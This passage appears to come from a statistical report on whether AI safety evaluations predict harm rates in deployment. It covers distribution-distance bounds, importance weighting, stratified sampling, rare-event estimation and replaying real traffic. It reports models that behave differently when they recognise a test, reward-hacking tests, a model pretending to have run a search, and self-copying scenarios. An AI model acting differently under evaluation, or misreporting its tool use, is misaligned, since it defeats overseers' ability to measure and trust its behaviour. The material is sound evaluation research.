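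A margin set by a formula is not necessarily safer than one picked by hand. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* proposes choosing the smallest margin at which the test reaches a chosen power, such as 80% when P = Q. But this ties the margin to the sample size. If the samples shrink from 5,000 prompts to 100, the margin becomes about seven times as wide, so a developer who collects less data faces an easier test. The European agency rejects this kind of reasoning for drugs. If no feasible trial can exclude a difference that matters, it wants the company to admit this instead of choosing an arbitrary margin that its trial can meet. That rule is better for safety evaluations too. For rare kinds of prompt, developers will often have to admit that the comparison can't show what they need.

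A margin fixed in advance can still be too wide. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials of ximelagatran, a drug for preventing strokes, that had to show it was no more than two percentage points worse than the standard treatment. Both succeeded, but an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration judged the margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly because of concerns about liver damage. The agency also rejected evidence from a trial of a heart-valve procedure because the trial's margin was too wide, even though the result was highly significant.

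In another case, the maker of an inhaled insulin had set no margin. The agency's reviewer still accepted that the drug was no worse than the alternative, because insulins already had a standard margin of 0.4 percentage points in a blood-sugar measure and the confidence interval ended at 0.3. Safety evaluation has no such conventions yet, so a developer's margin will be open to dispute no matter when the developer sets it.

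Publishing the confidence interval lets readers apply their own margins, but they may be tempted to quote the narrowest margin that the data happen to pass. According to an analysis by Ng that Campbell and Gustafson cite, this habit does not raise the rate of false declarations of equivalence, but it makes the result less likely to replicate. If a researcher picks the narrowest of a great many margins, a second study of the same size has only about a 50% chance of confirming the result.

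## From similar inputs to similar rates of harm

A developer that has decided how much error it can accept in a predicted harm rate must still work out how much the evaluation inputs can differ from deployment inputs. The simplest formula holds for any model, but it is too conservative to be much use for rare harms. Less conservative formulas require facts about the model that can't be learned by comparing inputs.

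### The basic bound

Suppose for now that the model behaves the same way on a given input in evaluation and in deployment, so that one function h describes both. The difference between the two harm rates is then

E_P[h] − E_Q[h] = Σ h(x) [P(x) − Q(x)].

Since h(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest if h is 1 on every input that is more common under P and 0 on all the others. The sum then adds up everything by which P exceeds Q, which is the total variation distance. The same argument with P and Q exchanged covers the other direction, so

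|E_P[h] − E_Q[h]| ≤ TV(P, Q).

A developer who can accept an error of one percentage point therefore needs a total variation distance of at most 0.01. No smaller limit on the error holds for every model, because the h just described produces an error exactly equal to the total variation distance.

If the developer knows that no input has a harm rate above H, the limit falls to H × TV(P, Q). In the three-category service described earlier, H is 0.05 and the distance is 0.38, so the harm rates can differ by at most 0.019. They actually differ by 0.0189, because nearly all the harm comes from the category whose share differs most. For a real model, H is unknown, and a single jailbreak that always works raises it to 1.

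Real harm rates can be far smaller than one percentage point. Williams and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT traffic. The rates ran from 2.2 per 100,000 replies, for reasoning that mentions being evaluated, to 322.3, for stating as fact something the model's own reasoning treats as untrue. If an evaluation finds one of these rates, the bound guarantees that the rate in deployment is at most twice as high only when the distance is no larger than the rate itself. The last column of the table uses the earlier power formula to show how many held-out inputs the best possible classifier would need for an 80% chance of detecting a distance of that size.

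| Misbehaviour | Rate per 100,000 replies | Largest distance allowed | Held-out inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 0.0032 | 600,000 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 | 0.0011 | 5.1 million |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.00011 | 480 million |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 3.7 | 0.000037 | 4.5 billion |

Even very realistic data would not meet most of these limits. GPT-5.2 labelled OpenAI's real and simulated conversations as tests about equally often, but the two sets are still at least about 0.0026 apart. At that distance, the basic bound allows an error of 260 per 100,000, which is higher than nearly all of the rates OpenAI measured.

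### One missing prompt in 1,000, with a harm rate

In the running example, P = 0.999 Q + 0.001 R, where R is a kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. Suppose that the model gives a harmful reply to 10% of the missing prompts and to none of the others. Then E_Q[h] = 0 and

E_P[h] = 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001.

That is 10 harmful replies per 100,000, close to GPT-5.4's rate for help with non-violent wrongdoing. A service that receives ten million prompts a day would give 1,000 harmful replies a day. The evaluation would find none of them, and adding more prompts from Q would not help.

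The basic bound allows a gap of 0.001, ten times the real one, because it must hold even for a model that fails on every missing prompt. The developer could use the tighter limit if it knew that the harm rate on those prompts was at most 10%, but it has never tested the model on them.

Switching to real prompts would solve only part of the problem. A random sample of 5,000 production prompts would contain five of the missing kind on average, but the chance of seeing at least one harmful reply would be only 39%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 prompts.

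### What a clean result leaves open

The gap can be far larger when P and Q are far apart. Kaur shows this with a model that always does harm on inputs in a set A and never on others, so its harm rate is Q(A) in evaluation and P(A) in deployment. If Q(A) is 1 in 10,000 and P(A) is 0.99, an evaluation of 520 prompts shows no harm 95% of the time, yet 99% of deployment inputs lead to harm. Since Q(A) can be arbitrarily close to 0 and P(A) arbitrarily close to 1, no limit below 100% covers every case.

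This is consistent with the basic bound, because the total variation distance between P and Q is nearly 1 here, and at that distance the bound allows almost any gap between their rates of harm. A smaller limit on the distance can let a developer draw a conclusion about deployment from a clean result. If the developer somehow knew that the distance was at most 0.01, then 520 clean replies would limit the deployment rate to 0.57% + 1% = 1.57%, with 95% confidence.

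The 0.57% upper limit would remain even if P and Q were equal. A model with harm rate p answers n independent prompts without a harmful reply with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability of no harmful replies to 520 prompts is 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 59%. When a test finds no harmful replies, the 95% upper limit is the harm rate at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 0.57% for 520 prompts.

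| Clean prompts | 95% upper limit on the rate | Chance of missing 1 in 1,000 | Chance of missing 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 36.8% |

A clean run of 520 prompts only limits the rate to 0.57%, or 570 per 100,000. That is higher than every rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, so the run could not have ruled out any of them. Prompts that share templates weaken the test further, because correlated replies are more likely to all be clean.

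Kaur does not dismiss such evaluations. If the prompts represent deployment, a clean result is good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Suppose a developer thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean replies, the probability of the higher rate should fall from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher one falls only to about 44%.

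### The kernel version

Total variation distance is hard to estimate for text, so a bound that uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) looks more practical. Gretton and colleagues define MMD as the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, over a class of functions with norm at most 1. For any function with a finite norm, the difference is therefore at most the norm times the MMD.

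The bound also follows from the long list of numbers ψ(x) behind a kernel, introduced earlier. Suppose that the harm rate is a weighted sum of these numbers, h(x) = w·ψ(x), for some fixed list of weights w. Then

|E_P[h] − E_Q[h]| = |w·(μ_P − μ_Q)| ≤ ‖w‖ × MMD(P, Q).

The norm of h, written ‖h‖, is the length of the shortest list w that works, so the gap is at most ‖h‖ × MMD(P, Q). The developer can estimate MMD(P, Q) from inputs alone, but ‖h‖ depends on how the model behaves.

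The norm measures both the size of a function and how abruptly it changes. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) gives a useful inequality for this. For a kernel that equals 1 on identical inputs,

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ ‖h‖ × √(2 − 2k(x, x′)).

Suppose two prompts differ only by a code word that unlocks harmful behaviour, so that h jumps from 0 to 1, and their kernel similarity is 0.99. Then ‖h‖ is at least 1/√0.02, or about 7.1. If the similarity is 0.9999, ‖h‖ is at least about 71. With 5,000 prompts on each side, sampling error alone can add about 0.02 to the upper limit on MMD. The kernel bound would then allow harm rates to differ by at least 14 percentage points in the first case, and by any amount in the second.

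A sharp trigger may have no finite norm. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains that functions with a finite norm under the Gaussian kernel are infinitely differentiable, which rules out a sudden step. Matérn kernels allow rougher functions, but abrupt changes still increase the norm. A narrower bandwidth makes near-duplicates less similar, so a trigger adds less to the norm. However, most prompts then count as unrelated, and the norm grows with the number of different prompts on which the model does harm.

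Testing can't reveal the norm either. The developer can calculate the smallest norm of any function that fits the harm rates on tested prompts, but this is a lower limit and the bound needs an upper one. One more prompt with a surprising result could raise the lower limit sharply. The formula also assumes that the features determine h. If two prompts have the same embedding but different harm rates, no function of the embedding can describe the model's behaviour, and the bound doesn't apply.

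### The term that inputs cannot estimate

Research on *domain adaptation*, which studies how a classifier trained on one kind of data performs on another, ran into the same problem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the best-known bound. To apply it here, suppose a developer uses evaluation results to train a rule c that predicts from an input whether the model's reply will be harmful. Let err_Q(c) and err_P(c) be the rule's error rates in evaluation and deployment. The bound, leaving out sampling error, is

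err_P(c) ≤ err_Q(c) + D + λ.

D measures how far apart the input distributions P and Q are. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of rules of the chosen type, between how often the two rules disagree on inputs from P and how often they disagree on inputs from Q. D is never larger than the total variation distance between P and Q, and the developer can estimate D from unlabelled inputs if the rules are simple enough.

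λ is the lowest total error, evaluation plus deployment, that any single rule of the chosen type can achieve. Call that best rule c*. The proof takes three steps:

1. In deployment, c errs at most as often as c* errs plus how often the two disagree.
2. They disagree in deployment at most D more often than in evaluation.
3. In evaluation, they disagree at most as often as c errs plus how often c* errs.

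Adding these up gives err_Q(c) + D, plus the two error rates of c*, which together are λ.

If λ is small, one rule predicts harm well in both settings, and similar inputs are good evidence that c will keep working. But λ depends on which deployment inputs lead to harm, which is what the developer wants to predict. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) states that λ cannot be estimated without labels from the target, which here is deployment. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), such bounds inevitably contain a term of this kind. If err_Q(c) is 2%, D is zero and λ is 0.30, c could be wrong on up to 32% of deployment inputs.

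*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an extreme example. Evaluation inputs lie at the odd multiples of a tiny step along a line, and deployment inputs lie at the even multiples. Any interval contains nearly the same share of each, so a comparison based on intervals finds almost no difference. But all evaluation inputs have the label 0 and all deployment inputs have the label 1, so a rule that is perfect in evaluation is wrong on almost all of deployment, and λ is close to 1. A prompt comparison could fail in the same way if real prompts contained a formatting mark that affected the model's behavior but was missing from the features being compared.

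The example also satisfies covariate shift, because no point changes its label. The same paper proves that even when covariate shift holds and the inputs are close, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed without labels from deployment. It also points out that when inputs rarely repeat, almost any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. Since nearly all prompts are unique, a developer can rarely check the assumption by looking for the same prompt in both samples.

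### The same text with different behaviour

The basic bound assumed that one function h describes the model in both settings. Now let h_Q(x) be the harm rate on input x during evaluation, and h_P(x) the rate on the same x in deployment. The gap splits into two parts:

E_P[h_P] − E_Q[h_Q] = (E_P[h_Q] − E_Q[h_Q]) + E_P[h_P − h_Q].

The first part comes from different inputs and is at most TV(P, Q). The second comes from different behaviour on the same inputs, so comparing inputs cannot bound it. If x is only the user's message, the second part accounts for the whole fall in the failure rate in Anthropic's test with and without a system prompt.

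The software around a model can also have a large effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models inside a "map-reduce" scaffold, software that splits up a task and combines the answers. On identical questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the scaffold moved the scores of Claude Opus and Llama 4 in opposite directions, and the two changes differed by 35.6 percentage points. A developer therefore can't apply the same correction for a scaffold to every model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) also found that three leading models reacted in qualitatively different ways to the same changes in the surrounding system. That paper scored only three aspects of how the models interact with users, so it is weaker evidence about harm.

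The settings used to generate replies can also change the failure rate. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran identical prompts many times at different *temperatures*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. For a small Gemma model, the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In a separate comparison, the rate for GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures at temperature 0 were garbled text rather than harmful replies, so the drop does not show that higher temperatures made it safer.

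Less visible differences can cause larger errors. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, but production had 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to the simulated environment rather than to changes in users' conversations. They suspect that such mismatches arose mainly because the software that generated the replies differed from the version used in production.

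Evaluation awareness can affect both parts of the gap. If the cue that reveals a test is in the text, P and Q differ, and a good enough comparison could detect the difference. If the cue lies outside the recorded text, for example in a tool that the log omits, the recorded inputs match even though the behaviour differs. In OpenAI's study, a monitor model rated from 0 to 100 how much reasoning about oversight affected GPT-5.2's decisions. The average was 72.7 in reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in production. These ratings are a model's judgements, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the assumption of a single h for such tests.

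A developer can estimate the second part directly by running the same random sample of inputs through both the evaluation set-up and the full production system. Any consistent difference in harm rates then comes from the difference in set-up. *Safety Under Scaffolding* also recommends testing each configuration separately. The comparison can measure the effects of system prompts, tools and sampling software, but not of evaluation awareness if the model can recognise both runs as tests.

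### When a rejected test does not matter

All of these bounds are upper limits on the gap, which may be much smaller. Suppose half of evaluation prompts concern programming and half cooking, while in deployment 90% concern programming and 10% cooking. The total variation distance is 0.4, and a few dozen prompts from each source would probably be enough to reject P = Q. But if the model's harm rate is 0.1% on both subjects, its overall rate is 0.1% in both evaluation and deployment.

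To see when this happens, let r(x) = P(x)/Q(x), which is above 1 for inputs that are more common in deployment. If every input that occurs under P can also occur under Q, then E_P[h] = E_Q[r h]. Since r averages 1 under Q,

E_P[h] − E_Q[h] = Cov_Q(r, h).

The gap in harm rates between deployment and evaluation is the covariance between how over-represented an input is in deployment (r) and how likely it is to lead to harm (h). If a two-sample test rejects, it shows only that r varies across inputs. The harm rates are still equal if h is the same for all inputs or uncorrelated with r, no matter how far apart the distributions are.

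So a rejection is a reason to look for the cause, but not enough reason to discard the evaluation. Forecasts from old WildChat conversations were within a factor of three of GPT-5-series production rates for most categories, even though almost any test would distinguish those conversations from current traffic. An error of up to threefold is large for some decisions, but far smaller than the basic bound would allow.

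To check for a link between r and h, the developer can train a classifier to tell the two samples apart, sort held-out evaluation prompts by how strongly the classifier assigns them to deployment, divide them into groups in that order, and compare the model's harm rate across the groups. If the rate is about the same in all of them, the differences the classifier found probably matter little for harm. With 5,000 prompts split evenly into five groups and a harm rate of 1%, each group would contain about ten harmful replies, enough to reveal a large trend but not a small one. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, most groups would contain no harmful replies.

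The check also covers only the kinds of prompts in the evaluation set. In the running example, Q gives the missing kind probability zero, so the covariance formula does not apply. Every group would have a harm rate of zero, even though the service gave 1,000 harmful replies a day.

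## Evaluations that are meant to differ from ordinary traffic

Some evaluation sets should not resemble deployment traffic. Williams and colleagues distinguish pre-release tests meant to forecast how often a model will misbehave in use, which require inputs like the real ones, from tests meant to stress the model in situations that are very unlikely to occur in production.

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 asks for help with building a weapon, and the model helps 2% of the time. A random sample of 5,000 production prompts has about a 5% chance of containing even one such request, and a 0.1% chance of drawing a harmful reply from the model. If an evaluation set contains 500 such requests, the model will give ten harmful replies on average. To make that set match average traffic, the developer would have to replace nearly all of it with ordinary requests, such as homework questions and recipes,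 and would no longer see the failure.

A larger sample of real traffic helps only up to a point. OpenAI does not expect its replays of past conversations to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and still considers red-teaming necessary. Past traffic also lacks tasks that only the new model can do. Attackers adapt to the model they are attacking, as Jones and colleagues note, so attacks on the previous model are an imperfect guide to attacks on the new one.

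A two-sample test that compares a stress test with all traffic should therefore reject the hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. If it doesn't, either the test has too little power or the stress test's prompts are not as unusual as the developer intended.

### Judging a stress test by what it can detect

Kaur proposes judging a stress test by its *discrimination*, meaning how much more often it elicits harm from an unsafe model than from an acceptable one. Suppose the test elicits harm from an unsafe model with probability q₁ and from an acceptable one with probability q₀. If the test elicits no harm, we should multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

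If an attack procedure breaks unacceptable models 90% of the time (q₁ = 0.9) and acceptable ones 10% of the time (q₀ = 0.1), one failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by nine. A fixed benchmark that has to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 needs about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much. But if the procedure also breaks acceptable models 85% of the time, a failed attempt divides the odds by only 1.5. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to show that a failed attempt is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

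To measure q₁, a developer can run the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, the developer must count them as one trial.

### Comparing one part of traffic at a time

A developer can still test whether a stress test resembles the part of traffic it stands for. Deployment traffic is a mixture of components, such as coding requests, conversations with users in crisis, and attacks. Let component k have share sₖ and distribution Pₖ, and let Qₖ be the distribution of the evaluation prompts meant to represent it. Applying the basic bound to each component gives

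|E_P[h] − Σ sₖ E_{Qₖ}[h]| ≤ Σ sₖ TV(Pₖ, Qₖ).

If attacks make up 1% of traffic and the evaluation's attacks are at a distance of 0.3 from real ones, this mismatch adds at most 0.003 to the error in the overall harm rate. But the harm rate among attacks, which may be the number the developer cares about, could still be off by up to 0.3.

The comparison needs a sample of the real component. A large service can collect one even for rare requests, since a type of request that makes up one prompt in 10,000 will occur about 1,000 times in ten million prompts. Real attacks are harder to collect because no large public collection of them exists and a company's filters find mainly the obvious ones.

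Some evaluations simulate a situation that has never occurred, such as an agent discovering a chance to copy itself to another server. The developer can still test the realism of the environment alone by running ordinary tasks in it, as Souly and colleagues did. If a judge can tell these simulated sessions from real ones, the agent may also recognise the environment as a test when the task is dangerous.

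### Reweighting the evaluation prompts

A developer might also try to forecast the deployment harm rate from a mismatched set by counting some prompts more than others. The right weight for a prompt x is the ratio P(x)/Q(x) from the previous section, called the *importance weight*, w(x). With this weight, the average of w(x)h(x) over Q equals the deployment harm rate.

In the three-category service, the weights are 2 for programming, 1.27 for personal advice and 0.05 for dangerous substances. Applying these weights changes the evaluation set's harm rate from 2.03% to 0.138%, which is the deployment rate.

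For real text, nobody knows P(x) or Q(x), but a classifier can estimate their ratio. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of evaluation and deployment prompts, and it gives prompt x a probability c(x) of coming from deployment. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = c(x) / [1 − c(x)].

If the two samples differ in size, the developer multiplies this ratio by the number of evaluation prompts divided by the number of deployment prompts. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) estimates weights this way from embeddings of sound recordings. When the two samples are easy to separate, the method is sensitive to small errors in the probability. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a probability of 0.999 gives a weight of 999, so an error of less than one percentage point can change the weight about tenfold.

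Weighting corrects only for differences in the inputs. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses weighting to predict a language model's score on a new benchmark from its results on an old one, assuming that the mix of prompts fully determines the expected score. This assumption is reasonable when the same software runs both benchmarks, but it fails when deployment adds a system prompt or tools that change the model's behaviour.

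### Inputs that the evaluation set lacks

Weighting also requires Q to give some probability to every input that occurs under P and can lead to harm, so it can't help in the running example of one missing prompt in 1,000.

Thin coverage is nearly as bad as none. Suppose Q includes the missing kind of prompt at a rate of one in 100,000, so its weight is 100, and the model fails on 10% of such prompts. The true harm rate is 0.01%. An evaluation of 5,000 prompts will give an estimate of zero about 99.5% of the time. Nearly all other evaluations of that size will contain one failure and give an estimate of 100/5,000 = 2%, 200 times too high. The estimate is correct on average but almost never close to the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage" and says it can make the weights extremely large or the estimate collapse.

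One remedy is to mix in some real traffic. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this in its search for rare errors on saturated benchmarks. If a share λ of the prompts comes from P and the rest from Q, the weight becomes

P(x) / [λP(x) + (1 − λ)Q(x)] ≤ 1/λ.

With 10% real traffic, no weight can exceed 10.

### How 1,000 prompts become 31

Unequal weights also reduce the amount of information in a sample. The usual measure is

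effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

With equal weights this equals the number of prompts. If one prompt has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1.

Suppose an evaluation set has 970 attacks and 30 ordinary prompts, while deployment traffic is 1% attacks and 99% ordinary. Each attack then has a weight of 0.01/0.97 ≈ 0.0103, and each ordinary prompt has a weight of 0.99/0.03 = 33. The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to about 32,670. The effective sample size is

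1,000² / 32,670 ≈ 31.

The 970 attacks contribute almost nothing, because together they stand for 1% of traffic.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces this formula back through several approximations and finds it unreliable. The formula ignores h, so it gives the same answer for every kind of harm. Suppose that in this example the model fails on 5% of attacks and never on ordinary prompts. The weighted estimate is then 50 harmful replies per 100,000, with a standard error of about 7. Matching that precision would take about 102,000 random production prompts, whereas the formula gives 31.

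But the developer doesn't know that ordinary prompts are harmless. If all 30 ordinary prompts in the set get harmless replies, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate for ordinary prompts is still 9.5%, and such prompts make up 99% of traffic. So although the 1,000 prompts are excellent for measuring harm from attacks, they are nearly useless for ruling out harm from ordinary prompts.

The formula's result also can't fall below 1, so it doesn't indicate when the true variance is infinite. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) treats the result as unreliable when the largest weights have a heavy-tailed distribution.

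Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, weighting needs about exp(KL(P‖Q)) prompts, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier in MAUVE. The divergences of independent features add, so the required sample grows exponentially with the number of features. If prompts differ on 20 independent features with a divergence of 0.5 each, the total is 10 and the developer needs about 22,000 prompts. With 40 such features, the developer needs about 485 million.

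For a rare harm, the divergence that matters is between the *harmful* deployment inputs and Q, so a deliberate mismatch can help. Suppose that 5% of attacks always succeed and nothing else causes harm. Harmful inputs then make up 0.05% of deployment and 4.85% of the evaluation set above. The required sample is on the order of 1/0.0005 = 2,000 prompts from deployment, but only 1/0.0485 ≈ 21 from the evaluation set.

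### Choosing the weights before sampling

*Stratified sampling* avoids having to estimate the weights. The developer samples real traffic unevenly, but controls how unevenly:

1. Run a cheap filter over a month of traffic and record what share it flags as risky.
2. Draw a random sample from the flagged prompts and another from the rest.
3. Run the new model on both samples and measure its harm rate in each.
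4. Multiply each harm rate by that group's share of traffic, and add the results.

Suppose the filter flags 1% of prompts, and the model fails on 5% of those and on one in 100,000 of the rest. The overall harm rate is 51 per 100,000. A simple random sample of 10,000 prompts estimates this rate with a standard error of about 23 per 100,000. With 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged prompts, the standard error is about 5.4 per 100,000. A simple random sample would need roughly 175,000 prompts to be that precise.

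Nearly all of this gain comes from oversampling the flagged prompts. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) gives a formula that splits the variance of an average into a part within groups and a part between them. Stratification removes the part between groups, which is only about 5% of the total here, so sampling each group in proportion to its share of traffic would barely help.

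The main advantage over reweighting a handwritten set is that a bad filter does not bias the estimate, though it does make it less precise. If the filter misses attacks in Portuguese, the developer still has a known chance of drawing them from the unflagged group. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) uses a similar design for tests of money-laundering detection. It keeps every illicit transaction and gives every legitimate one a positive chance of selection.

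The unflagged group still limits what the developer can conclude. Its 5,000 prompts will usually produce no harmful replies, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.06% on the group's harm rate. That limit is equivalent to about 59 harmful replies per 100,000 prompts across all traffic, which is more than the true overall harm rate.

Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for future versions of deployment simulation. This method doesn't work for attacks that experts write by hand, because those attacks weren't sampled from traffic with a known probability. Developers can use a set of these attacks to estimate how often the model fails when someone tries that kind of attack, but to forecast harm in deployment, they must also estimate how often people will try it.

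### Forecasting the worst query

Even a sample of attacks may be too small to include one that works. To address this, Jones and colleagues estimate each query's elicitation probability p, which measures how close a failed attack came to succeeding, and extrapolate from the highest values.

The method assumes that −log p for the most dangerous of n queries falls as a power of n, and it fits this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation set. For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, so that −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its value. If it falls to two-thirds again with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

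Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that a version of Claude wrote about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

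Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query's probability would exceed one half.

The forecast assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test cases where the distributions differ. A developer who uses the method on attacks should therefore compare its evaluation attacks with real attacks, not with all traffic. The largest deployments in the experiments were only about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation set, while real services receive billions of queries.

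### Estimating rare replies to one prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address the computation needed to measure h(x) when it is very small in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They asked five small open-weight models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

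To avoid drawing so many replies, they apply importance weighting to replies instead of prompts. They alter the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Both probabilities can be computed exactly, so the weights don't have to be estimated with a classifier. To avoid extreme weights, they can mix the two models or switch back to the original after the first few words. The method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. With 500 replies, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

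They also found that h(x) can change enormously with wording. They had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each question. For one question to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other users word the same request differently.

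Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, with good accuracy. But a random split usually puts paraphrases of the same question on both sides, so the two sets are much more alike than an evaluation and next month's traffic. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm, and the experiments did not cover reasoning models or long conversations. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model, without using the unsafe version, and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written replies that look likely to end in harm.

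### Rare inputs and the choice of distribution

Other methods search for rare inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often tiny language models would produce a particular next token when given random strings of tokens. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. With about 65,000 runs of the model per estimate, importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's activations, and both did better than plain random sampling. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that for the rarest targets, importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of zero.

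*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) finds rare inputs in stages. Each stage keeps the prompts with the most severe results and generates variations of them, and the next stage repeats this with a higher threshold. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the overall probability, so four stages that each keep one prompt in ten reach events with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method needs only the model's replies, so the paper could also use it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to measure how often prompts cause extremely long replies.

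The paper's prompts come from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into strings of tokens. Changing the procedure substantially changed the estimated probabilities. The paper cautions that its results should be read "not as estimates of deployment prevalence" but as measures for comparing models under the same conditions.

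## Replaying real traffic and checking the forecasts

A developer with access to its own traffic can test a new model on that traffic instead of proving that a separate evaluation set resembles it. In deployment simulation, the developer takes real conversations with its current model, has the new model write the next reply in each, and uses the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Once the new model is released, the developer can measure the real rate and see how far off the forecast was.

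The forecast is the average of h over P_old, where h describes the new model, and it predicts the average of h over P_new. The developer still has to assume that traffic will change little at launch and that the model will behave the same way in the replay as in the product. The developer can check both assumptions once the new model is in use.

### From a sampled conversation to a published rate

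Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, using software and tools as close as possible to the real product's.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a list of misbehaviours and a grading instruction for each, then measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
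5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains an early forecast of this kind. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. It expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would stop some of the violating replies. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000.

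The study used 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each forecast starts from the previous model's conversations, so the four deployments give three forecasts, each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven of these are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production results, but made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

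### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

The simplest forecast is whether a rate will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, the difficult real conversations described earlier, which they call Challenging Prompts. If a new model does worse on these prompts than the last one, the benchmark predicts a higher rate of disallowed content in production. The benchmark covers nine kinds of disallowed content, so three releases give 27 comparisons.

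| Change in the production rate | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Neither method did much better than a coin toss on the small changes. On the large ones, the two methods gave different answers five times, and the simulation was right each time. If each method were equally likely to be right when their answers differed, the chance of this would be 1 in 32.

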